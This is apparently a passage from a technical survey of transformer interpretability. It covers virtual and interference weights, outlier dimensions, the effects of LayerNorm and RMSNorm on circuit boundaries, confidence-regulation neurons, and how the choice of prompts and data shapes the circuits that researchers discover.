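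The comparison holds only for explanations that agree about every experiment. If a is the whole mechanism, the output should disappear when we remove a, but if b is the whole mechanism, the output should survive. The output survives the removal of either signal, so both explanations are incomplete, and "the larger of a and b" is better than either. The two circuits that compare four inputs are a harder case because the relabelling translates every intervention on one into an intervention on the other with the same effect. Whether the second circuit has a separate variable for the equality of inputs 3 and 4 therefore depends on which changes to its state we treat as basic.

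## Can parts be separated when all share the residual stream?

In a transformer, all the signals travel in one running sum, the residual stream, so it is harder to change one signal without affecting another than if each had its own wire. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can remove one head's output from it and know exactly what they have changed. But every block can read whatever earlier blocks have added, so the graph of connections has an edge between almost every pair of components. Most of these edges probably matter little for any one behaviour.

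### Virtual weights

We can measure the strength of the connection between two distant components by multiplying the earlier one's output matrix by the later one's input matrix. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of this product *virtual weights*. For two neurons or two transcoder latents, the virtual weight is a dot product. If the first neuron writes along (2, 0) and the second reads along (3, 1), the virtual weight is 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6, however many layers lie between them. An attention head reads the stream through separate matrices for queries, keys and values, so it has three sets of virtual weights with each earlier component.

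A virtual weight describes only the direct connection. Some neurons and heads seem to clear space in the stream by reading information from it and writing the negative back. If a neuron in a layer between our two neurons cancels the first one's output, the signal never reaches the second neuron, but the virtual weight is still 6. The cancellation appears in the graph as another edge, from the middle neuron to the second neuron.

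Two components have no direct connection if their virtual weights are all zero, which requires the directions the earlier one writes to be perpendicular to the directions the later one reads. Heads could in principle achieve this, since each one reads and writes only 64 or 128 dimensions. But the stream has too few dimensions to give every component its own. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 the earlier neurons outnumber the dimensions by about 100 to 1. Random directions are not quite perpendicular either, since two of them in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.04.

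### A stream without natural axes

Perhaps we could instead divide the stream by its coordinates and treat each one as a channel. In the example above, the first neuron writes only to coordinate 1, which looks like such a channel. Now suppose we rotate everything that any component writes by 45 degrees, and have every reader undo the rotation before it reads. This is the same as rotating the reading directions by 45 degrees too:

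| | Writes | Reads | Contribution of each coordinate | Virtual weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | 6 and 0 | 6 |
| After | (1.41, 1.41) | (1.41, 2.83) | 2 and 4 | 6 |

The connection now uses both coordinates, but the network computes the same function. This holds even with the rescaling before each read, because RMSNorm commutes with rotation (*ARO*, 2026).

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) took a trained model with 200 million parameters, whose normalisation they had made independent of the axes, and applied random rotations to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The model's loss, about 3.02, changed far less than it does between training runs with different random starting values.

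Two models could therefore contain the same features along different coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that trained transformers with the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the stream, which researchers can learn from one batch of activations. They could then use one model's SAE encoder or steering vectors in another, though some would transfer better than others. The evidence comes from small models, up to Pythia-70m. The rotation matched the models' activations but not their weights, so two networks might share features and still have different weight components.

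### Why some coordinates stand out

Trained models have *outlier dimensions*, individual coordinates with unusually large values or weights across many layers. If the axes were completely arbitrary, each large feature should instead be spread over many coordinates. *BERT Busters* (2021) found a few outlier dimensions in six versions of the language model BERT. Disabling them altered less than 0.0001% of a model's parameters but badly disrupted its performance. They also occurred in four other transformers, including GPT-2, where disabling them had varying effects. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked them to how often tokens occur in the training text.

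Elhage and colleagues used *kurtosis* to look for favoured axes. This statistic is 3 for normally distributed numbers and rises when a few of them are extreme. If features point in random directions, the coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

To find the cause of the outliers, Elhage and colleagues trained a model whose layers all computed in one set of axes but communicated through a rotated stream. It learned as well as an ordinary model. The outliers appeared along the axes used inside the layers, not along those of the stream itself. When every read and write had its own random rotation, the outliers almost disappeared. They provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately. If the gradient for two weights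 stays at (3, 1), Adam soon takes equal steps along both axes, in the direction (1, 1). If one axis pointed along the gradient, Adam would follow the gradient. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient whichever axes are used.

Later experiments support this as a partial explanation. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models and found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with SGD, although the SGD model learned more slowly and predicted text worse. Changing Adam to track its gradient statistics in rotated axes removed the outliers without making the model worse. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* also found no favoured axes in a model trained with SGD.

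In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced Adam with Muon throughout a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole, but the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) fell only from 1,819 to 361. They also had to give normalisation a single scale for all coordinates and add a learned matrix next to the embeddings to bring it down to 0.04. A single scale isn't enough alone either, because the outliers remained when Elhage and colleagues tried it earlier with Adam.

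These results make it risky to treat an outlier dimension as a feature just because the model fails without it. Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier dimensions are by-products of the optimiser and correspond to nothing meaningful in the input, but Ferrando and colleagues cite researchers who take the damage from ablation as a sign that the dimensions encode knowledge about the task. Ablation can't settle which view is right, because later layers may only have adapted to a large value that is always there.

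Attention weights also show subtler signs of favoured axes. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) looked for coordinates where these weights are unusually large. In all 32 layers of LLaMA-2 7B, coordinate 1512 stood out in the output matrices and coordinate 2533 in the query matrices. They call such coordinates candidate communication channels. However, their ablations removed large weights or large singular values in general, so we don't know what these particular coordinates carry.

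*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that independently trained models have single coordinates with similar response patterns, though the effect is much weaker than in image networks. One untested explanation is that a coordinate gets its pattern from a few MLP neurons that supply most of its input. The axes are therefore not entirely arbitrary, but they fall far short of identifying a model's parts.

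### Three features in two dimensions

Even with the right features, the connections between them can mislead. Suppose a two-dimensional stream represents three features by arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

Each feature has a reader whose weights point along the feature's arrow. The virtual weight from a feature to its own reader is 1, and to each other reader it is −0.5. With a third dimension, these unwanted weights could all be zero.

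| Features on | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in the earlier example with five arrows, the unwanted weights do no harm after ReLU if only one feature is on, but they distort the readings when several are. The network connects feature 1 to feature 2 only because it has too few dimensions to keep them separate, but someone who looked only at the weights might conclude that feature 1 suppresses feature 2. This could even sound like a sensible mechanism if feature 1 were French text and feature 2 Python code.

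*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) discusses two main ways to define these unwanted connections. One compares each virtual weight with the weight that an ideal network with enough dimensions would have. By that standard, the whole −0.5 is interference. The other measures how the loss changes when we remove the weight. By that measure, the −0.5 is irrelevant if the features never occur together, and harmful if they do.

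In toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions, Olah and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starts agreed on the useful weights but not on the interference weights. In a more complicated toy model, the two kinds of weights overlapped in size, so size did not reliably distinguish them.

A single weight can also implement two useful connections. If two features point in opposite directions along one dimension and the network has to double both, one weight of 2 is enough. Parameter decomposition might count this weight as one part, while a graph of features would show two edges.

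### Interference in a trained language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic looked for the same problem in a real language model. They define interference weights as linear interactions between interpretable components, through the residual stream, that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Their transformer had one layer, a 256-dimensional stream and 2.9 million parameters. They left out normalisation so that the virtual weights would be the same for every input.

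They replaced the MLP block with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and added back its error. They then calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and logits, including those that pass through attention or determine where the model attends. These virtual weights numbered 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model.

They scored these weights in two ways. *Effectiveness* estimates how far removing a weight would move the model's output probabilities, as measured by KL divergence. For a weight w that leads directly to the logit of one token, it is

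½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability the model gives to that token. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its target is very unlikely whenever its source is active.

*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when a researcher removes the weight. Suppose a weight adds 1 to a token's logit and the model gives the token a probability of 0.2. When that token comes next, removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.865. When another token comes next, removing it lowers the loss by about 0.135. So the weight helps overall only if the token comes next in more than 13.5% of these cases, and below that rate it is harmful even if it is highly effective.

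Turner and colleagues' main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the last token, "E", follows "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. But because other contributions keep "utions" improbable, the weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When they ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and both are plausible continuations.

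Weight size was sometimes a good guide. The largest weights from a latent for Chinese text were helpful and led to tokens that begin Chinese characters. But a latent for the ends of French words had large, unhelpful weights to Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moved the weights to Arabic script down the list but left other harmful weights among the helpful ones.

Large weights can also cancel, as they did in a latent for line breaks in code. Its largest positive inputs came from token positions, but the position signal that arrived through attention nearly cancelled the one that arrived directly. Together they added little more than a constant, whatever the token's position. The most effective weights stopped the latent from activating on other kinds of white space.

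In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, and the best of these were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight of the same type. Among moderately effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed together, so no effectiveness threshold separates the two. Helpfulness is a more direct test, but measuring it takes a lot of compute. Turner and colleagues needed a billion tokens to estimate it for a sample, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

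Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. There were still far too many weights left to read. In a larger sample, about 48% of weights had a positive average helpfulness, although some of those averages could be due to chance. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of weights account for 90% of the total benefit. That would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The estimate is a sum of the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

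They doubt a better score would solve this and think the model needs better units. If it groups tokens, by language or part of speech for example, a few connections between groups might replace many between single tokens. Some of the transcoder's latents were polysemantic, and the attention heads probably were too. The two scores are also hard to apply to large models. The model was still improving when training stopped, so more training might have removed some of the interference.

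Another difficulty is that each virtual weight is a product of matrices that also determine many other virtual weights, so it isn't a separate piece of the network. Researchers can delete one from the expanded description but can't make the same edit by changing the original parameters.

### What counts as an edge

To draw a circuit from virtual weights, researchers have to decide which ones count as edges. Suppose three tokens each have a virtual weight to a possible next token:

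| Edge | Weight | How often the source occurs | Probability of the target there | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.000008 |
| B | 0.5 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| C | 3 | 1% | 0.3 | 0.009 |

If we count any weight above 2 as an edge, the circuit contains A and C. If we count any weight with an effectiveness above 0.001, the circuit contains B and C. Requiring both leaves only C and omits B, which affects the model's predictions about 250 times as much as A.

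A connection's effect is the better criterion for explaining what the model does on ordinary text. Circuit discovery methods such as ACDC and EAP already use a version of this criterion, scoring edges by their effect on chosen prompts. Attribution graphs also use activations from a particular prompt, and Olah and colleagues say avoiding interference weights was a main reason for developing them. But an effect on one prompt does not show whether a connection is useful in general.

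Effective edges can also hurt performance. Whether to keep them depends on whether the circuit should do the task well or match the model, which is also the difference between the benchmark scores CPR and CMD. Even edge A, despite its tiny effect on ordinary text, may belong in a circuit meant to predict failures on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause such examples. An attacker might find a text that makes A's target likely enough for the weight to change the answer.

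## What normalisation does to the boundaries between parts

Unlike Turner and colleagues' small model, an ordinary transformer rescales the residual stream before each block reads it, by an amount that depends on everything in the stream. Models use one of two formulas. For coordinate i of a vector x, they are

LayerNorm: γᵢ (xᵢ − μ) / σ + βᵢ

RMSNorm: γᵢ xᵢ / r

Here μ is the mean of the coordinates, σ is their standard deviation, and r is their root mean square. γ and β are learned and stay the same for every input. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, while LLaMA and Qwen models use RMSNorm.

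Researchers can fold most of LayerNorm into the neighbouring weights. If γ₁ is 2 and the next block multiplies coordinate 1 by 0.5, a single weight of 1 has the same effect. The constant β can become part of the block's bias. Subtracting the mean is linear, so researchers can build it into the matrices that write to the stream, which then produce only vectors whose coordinates average zero. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) sets out when RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm in this way without changing the model's predictions.

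The division by σ or r cannot be folded into the adjacent weights, because the divisor is different for every token. Batch normalisation uses a divisor that stays fixed after training, so it can be folded in completely.

### A scale that every part shares

Suppose one part of a network writes (3, 0) to a two-dimensional stream and another writes (0, 4). The scale r is √((9 + 16)/2), or 3.54, so a later block that reads only coordinate 1 receives 3/3.54, or 0.85. The table shows what happens if we change only the second part.

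| Second part writes | Scale r | Block reads | Block reads if r stays at 3.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 3.54 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| (0, 8) | 6.04 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| nothing | 2.12 | 1.41 | 0.85 |

The virtual weight from the second part to the block is zero, but doubling the second part's output cuts the block's reading by about 40%. Everything in the stream affects the normalisation scale, which affects every later reading. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that each component therefore affects almost every later one.

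Most of these effects are probably small. If a part's output is perpendicular to the rest of the stream and accounts for 1% of the stream's squared length, removing it changes the scale by only about 0.5%. Drawing the scale as its own node would avoid a separate edge for each of these effects, but then almost every circuit would contain that node.

### Holding the scale fixed

The usual remedy is to record the scale during a normal run and treat it as a constant, as attribution graphs and RelP do. Normalisation then only multiplies the stream by a fixed number, so the stream can again be split into separate terms.

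*Direct logit attribution* applies this to the model's output. It estimates how much a component's output c contributes to a token's logit as

(c / r) · u

where r is the recorded scale and u is the token's column in the unembedding matrix. The component's actual direct effect is the change in the logit when we subtract c from the final stream x and let the scale adjust to a new value r′:

(x / r) · u − ((x − c) / r′) · u

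If u reads only coordinate 1 in the example above, direct logit attribution gives the second part a contribution of 0. Its actual direct effect is about −0.6, because including it lowers the reading of the first part from 1.41 to 0.85.

Baroni and colleagues compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 stretches of text. The quantities differed on average by 49% of the typical size of a direct effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. Some of this gap may come from the test itself, because subtracting the whole of c is a form of zero ablation, which can change the length of the stream more than natural variation in the head's output would.

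### Models without normalisation

Another approach is to remove the division from the model itself. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced σ with a constant equal to its average over many tokens. This is a more drastic change than holding the scale fixed for attribution, which uses a new value for each token. Replacing every σ in GPT-2 small at once broke the model, and further training could not repair it, but replacing them one at a time, with some training after each step, worked.

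Baroni and colleagues extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They began with the normalisation before the MLP blocks, and handled the normalisation for an attention block's queries and keys separately from the normalisation for its values. They also added a term to the loss that penalised differences in σ between token positions. As a control, they gave other copies of the models the same amount of training with normalisation left in. The table gives the loss on filtered text from the Pile, a large public dataset.

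| Model | Original | Trained further with normalisation | Normalisation removed | Increase over original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

Further training alone accounts for some of the increase in loss, and for most of it in GPT-2 Large. Training the models for longer did not close the remaining gap. The filter removed sequences with tokens that never appeared in the training text for this procedure, such as control characters. On the unfiltered text, a few unusual sequences caused enormous errors, which raised the average loss of GPT-2 XL without normalisation to 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the median hardly changed.

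Removing normalisation reduced the error of direct logit attribution to exactly 0, because the two formulas are the same when the scale is constant. Attribution patching, the gradient estimate that EAP applies to edges, was no more accurate without normalisation on 480 indirect-object prompts, although researchers had blamed normalisation for many of its errors. Other nonlinear steps must therefore cause most of the errors on those prompts. Removing normalisation gives each component an exact share of the final logits, but a component can still change what later attention heads and MLP blocks do.

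The original GPT-2 may not have the same boundaries as the version trained to work without normalisation. Heimersheim thinks holding the scale fixed probably hides little of importance, because the model adapts so easily. His result shows that GPT-2 can learn to do without normalisation, but the original may still use it. He also leaves open whether findings about the new model would apply to the old one. Baroni and colleagues found that the two versions of GPT-2 Medium differ internally. The vector at the first token grows to a length of about 3,600 in the original, but stayed between about 300 and 500 in the version without normalisation. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention also fell, from 55% to 45%.

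GPT-2 is an old, small model, and newer experiments of this kind have also used small models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalisation steps from a model of about GPT-2's size so that a solver could check explanations of its circuits. The loss rose by only 0.0087, but the model's attention heads also used a simpler function than softmax.

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, trained models with up to 30 million parameters from scratch and gradually replaced normalisation with a fixed scaling. When they kept only the last normalisation, before the unembedding, the loss was 0.7% to 1.5% higher than with all normalisation kept. The last one was harder to remove because it prevents training from reducing the loss on tokens the model already gets right just by making the final vector longer.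 For example, if there are two possible tokens and the right one leads by 2 logits, its probability is 0.88. Doubling the length of the final vector would raise the lead to 4 logits and the probability to 0.98.

To do without normalisation, Kanavalau and colleagues had to penalise vectors whose length differed from a fixed target. Baroni and colleagues had only encouraged the vectors to have similar lengths, which may be one reason their models became overconfident.

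### When subspaces stay independent

An attention head often needs only one kind of information from the stream, such as each token's position. It can select this information if different kinds occupy different subspaces, or sets of directions. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) derives a stricter condition for models that normalise the stream before the head reads it, as most current models do.

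Suppose the stream is the sum of a position vector p and a token identity vector t. The head reads p/r, and r depends on t as well as p. The position signal is independent of the token only if p + t has the same length for every combination of position and token. This requires p and t to be perpendicular and each to have a constant length. For example, if p and t always have lengths 3 and 4, their sum always has length 5, whichever way each points within its own subspace.

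This condition conflicts with the common picture of a feature as a direction whose strength varies with the input. If the feature becomes stronger and nothing else in the stream compensates, the scale rises and every other signal shrinks.

Menary and colleagues predicted that such interference could make attention jump from one token to another, which they call *circuit collapse*. Suppose a head gives one token an attention score of 100 and another a score of 95. After softmax, the first gets over 99% of the attention. If interference makes the first token's key 10% shorter, its score falls to 90 and nearly all the attention goes to the second token. Changing only the query's length can't cause this, because it multiplies every score by the same amount.

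Menary and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers trained to add numbers. The condition held approximately, since 90% of the vectors that heads attended to had lengths within 20% of the median. They then added random noise to the lengths of the queries, keys and values. At a noise level of 11%, attention collapsed in 1% of the cases where a head's attention had been concentrated on one token. Two variants of the model reached the same rate at noise levels of 7.5% and 5.5%. Noise of 1% in every layer reduced accuracy by about 10%, but mostly through heads that spread their attention over several tokens, so collapse was not the main source of errors. They did not observe the interference occurring naturally.

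Normalising the queries, keys and values instead of the residual stream makes the parts easier to separate, because subspaces can then vary in length and overlap at an angle. In one experiment on addition, a model with this design was about as accurate as the usual design on familiar problems, but got only 47% of tokens right on more complex ones, compared with 67% for the usual design.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

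Some neurons act mainly by changing the scale that normalisation divides by. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last MLP block that have large output weights but hardly change any logit directly. These neurons write along directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores. Their output still makes the residual stream longer, so the last normalisation shrinks everything else in it. If one of two tokens leads by 2 logits and the neuron doubles the scale, the lead falls to 1. The leading token's probability drops from 0.88 to 0.73, but it remains the more likely of the two.

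To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated each neuron twice, once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two ablations had about the same effect. For six suspected confidence neurons in GPT-2 small, fixing the scale removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in several other model families, including in LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm.

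One of these neurons becomes more active when GPT-2 small continues a repeated sequence, partly because induction heads activate it. Capping its activation at its earlier average reduced the entropy of the output, a measure of the model's uncertainty, by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Whether it counts as part of the induction circuit depends on how the circuit is scored. The neuron matters if the circuit has to reproduce the model's probabilities, but hardly at all if the circuit only has to produce the right token. Direct logit attribution would miss the neuron under either score.

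Baroni and colleagues identified the same three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after removing normalisation. Ablating them changed the original model's loss but had no effect on the model without normalisation. The neurons had lost their function because it depended on the division that normalisation performs.

### Normalisation as a source of self-repair

Holding the scale fixed hides the work of confidence neurons, but it also removes the part of self-repair that comes from normalisation. A head's output often points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies whatever is left. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* gives the change in a token's logit, for a head with no other later effects, as

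(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's contribution

where S and S′ are the scales before and after ablation. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 1 of it, and ablation makes S 5% larger than S′. The change is 0.05 × 10 − 1.05 × 1, or −0.55. The logit falls by only about half of what the head contributed, although no other component has responded.

On the tokens where a head mattered most, compensation through the scale averaged about 30% of the head's direct effect across many heads and models. This is a rough figure, because the amounts varied widely and the calculation capped extreme values. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the scale decreased on 91% of these tokens with resampling ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation sometimes raised the logit that the head normally increases. The paper therefore suggests either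 avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale fixed.

### Outlier dimensions in larger models

Normalisation may also explain the outlier dimensions of the residual stream. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found dimensions in Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3 that stayed large for most tokens, whatever the input. Qiu and colleagues think the main function of these outliers is to increase the scale that normalisation divides by, which shrinks all the other dimensions.

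One piece of evidence is that γ is often tiny for these coordinates, for example 0.006 where the average is about 1. Suppose two ordinary coordinates have values of 3 and 4 and a γ of 1, and a third is an outlier with a value of 50 and a γ of 0.006. If the outlier's value were 0, the first coordinate would be 1.04 after RMSNorm. With the outlier at 50, the first coordinate is 0.10 and the outlier itself is only 0.01.

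Qiu and colleagues tested the idea by training models with 2 billion parameters. When they replaced normalisation with a function that acts on each coordinate separately, the largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 73, but the loss rose from 1.96 to 2.22. Adding learned gates, which let the model rescale its signals directly, reduced the loss to 1.97. In models that kept normalisation, adding gates after RMSNorm reduced the outliers and slightly improved the loss. This suggests that the models need a way to rescale their signals and use outliers when they have no better one.

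The optimiser could play a role even if this explanation is right. A large vector in any direction would raise the scale, so something else must explain why the vector lies along a single coordinate. These particular outliers also seem to help only modestly. In a model whose attention heads already had gates, limiting every activation in the stream to 10 raised the loss by only 0.003.

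## How training data and test data affect the parts found

Training data affect which parts form in a network, and test data affect which parts researchers find. If two researchers find different circuits in separately trained models, the models themselves may differ, but if they find different circuits by using different prompts on the same model, they may have described a single mechanism twice.

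### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested how much the choice of prompts matters by having models continue a repeated sequence of random words and varying only how common the words were. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, and the researchers matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition, the control, drew from all four bands in proportion to how often each word occurs in the models' training text. They ran ACDC on three samples of prompts for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

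The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, the average overlap was 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also bigger. Someone who compared only the diagrams might conclude that these models copy rare words by a different mechanism.

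If that were true, a circuit found on one band should work best on that band. Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the *universal core*, the edges found in all five conditions, and added the edges they considered specific to one band. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 points on the others, while adding random edges raised it by only 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band itself. In every model, the gain on a band's own prompts equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, so the test may have restored all the circuit's remaining edges, not just those unique to the band. Even so, the results show that the circuits work almost as well on other bands.

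The universal core alone kept 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in Pythia-1.4b. Adding every edge found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the models above 70 million parameters. Node-level scoring would have hidden how incomplete the core is, because it raised the core's accuracy in Pythia-1.4b from about 12% to about 97%.

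Much of the variation between circuits was noise. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three of its circuits, yet each circuit did about as well on the other samples of prompts as on its own sample. Activation patching also gave no sign of separate mechanisms. In models above 70 million parameters, copying the residual stream from one prompt into another made the model produce the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

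To check that the tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and answer from a memorised table after another. Six models learned both rules and passed a separate check, in which ablating attention heads damaged only the copying and ablating MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

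In a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, the circuits again differed between bands and transferred well between them, but the circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one family of models and two tasks. Because ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions together, they could have missed bands that use the same edge at different positions. Their transfer test could also miss an advantage of less than about 1 to 3 percentage points. They also do not establish whether the model has several complete pathways or ACDC merely selects among interchangeable edges.

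Word frequency affected when the models reached an answer. They settled on rare words 78% to 90% of the way through their layers, and on common words 61% to 72% of the way through. The evidence therefore favours a single copying mechanism, which takes longer on rare words, over a separate mechanism for each frequency band.

### Ordinary prompts on which circuits fail

Different circuits may do the same job, and a single circuit may fail on some of the prompts it is meant to explain. An average over prompts can hide these failures. If a circuit's divergence from the model is 1 on each of 990 prompts and 15 on each of the other 10, the average is only 1.14.

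For this reason, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the worst cases for three hand-built circuits. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 altered prompts and applied resampling ablation to everything outside the circuit. The table gives the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's over the million pairs.

| Circuit | Average | Exceeded by 1% of pairs | Worst pair |
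|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the model were certain of one answer, a divergence of 5.15 would mean the circuit gave that answer a probability of only about 0.6%. The worst pairs for the indirect-object circuit often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Perhaps some components outside the circuit matter only in such sentences. These prompts came from the task's own dataset, which has just eight objects, so the circuit might do even worse on other prompts.

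For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same altered prompt, which included a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even when the original prompt did not contain it. The word could only have come from the ablated components, so the circuit must have left out something important. The greater-than circuit was more reliable, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

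This test was stricter than the original one for the indirect-object circuit. An altered sentence could have a different object and place as well as different names, and KL divergence includes changes to the probability of every word. The original claim was only that the circuit explained the model's preference for one name over the other. A large divergence means that the circuit cannot replace the model on these sentences, though it may still choose the right name.

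Searching for rare failures requires many prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that a researcher needs about 1,000 independent samples to be 95% confident of a bound that holds for 99% of cases, and about 31,000 to be 99.9% confident of a bound that holds for 99.9% of cases. Neither bound applies to kinds of prompts that the researcher did not sample.

### Circuits that survive changes to the examples

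*Certified Circuits* addresses the dependence on examples with a procedure that can be added to any discovery method. It runs the method 1,000 times, each time on a random subset of the examples, and counts how often each component is chosen. In the default settings for image models, each run leaves out each example with probability 0.6. The procedure certifies components chosen in more than 95% of runs as part of the circuit, and those rejected in more than 95% as outside it. It leaves the rest uncertified and excludes them from the circuit.

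The guarantee covers up to r changes to the dataset, where each change adds, removes or replaces one example. With p the probability of leaving out an example and τ the required share of runs,

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1, because a replaced example can only affect the runs that include it, which are 40% of the total. A component chosen in more than 95% of runs would therefore still be chosen in more than 55%. It would keep its majority but might fall below the 95% threshold, so it could move into the abstained group if a researcher repeated the procedure on the changed dataset. Leaving out more examples increases r. With p = 0.9, r is 5, but each run then uses only about a tenth of the examples.

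In GPT-2 small, certified circuits chose the right name on every indirect-object prompt with 58% fewer edges than the best circuits from EAP-IG alone. For the greater-than task, they needed 75% fewer edges. In image classifiers, a circuit was found for each class and tested on images of that class. The certified circuits for ResNet-101 averaged 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for uncertified circuits and 78% for the full model.

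On a set of difficult images, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. This is poor evidence that the circuits explain the model, since a circuit that succeeds where the model fails is not doing what the model does. Each circuit also received only images of its own class, so a circuit for crocodiles could have scored 100% by always answering "crocodile". The certified circuit for digital watches left out neurons that respond to hands and wrists, which makes it a purer detector of watches, but the original model may well use wrists to recognise a watch.

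A stable circuit can also be incomplete. Suppose again that a network outputs the larger of two equal signals, a and b, and that small differences between the examples lead the discovery method to choose a in half the runs and b in the rest. Neither signal reaches the 95% threshold, so the certified circuit omits both. The guarantee also covers only a few changes to the examples, whereas moving from common words to rare ones replaces every example.

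### The text used to train a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also depend on the researcher's choice of text, because they learn their directions from the network's activations on it. Suppose a network represents colour and shape separately, but in the SAE's training text every square is blue and every circle is red. The SAE can then reconstruct every activation with two latents, one for blue squares and one for red circles. If the text also includes red squares and blue circles, the SAE has to distinguish four combinations and might learn separate latents for colour and shape, even though the network's own representations have not changed.

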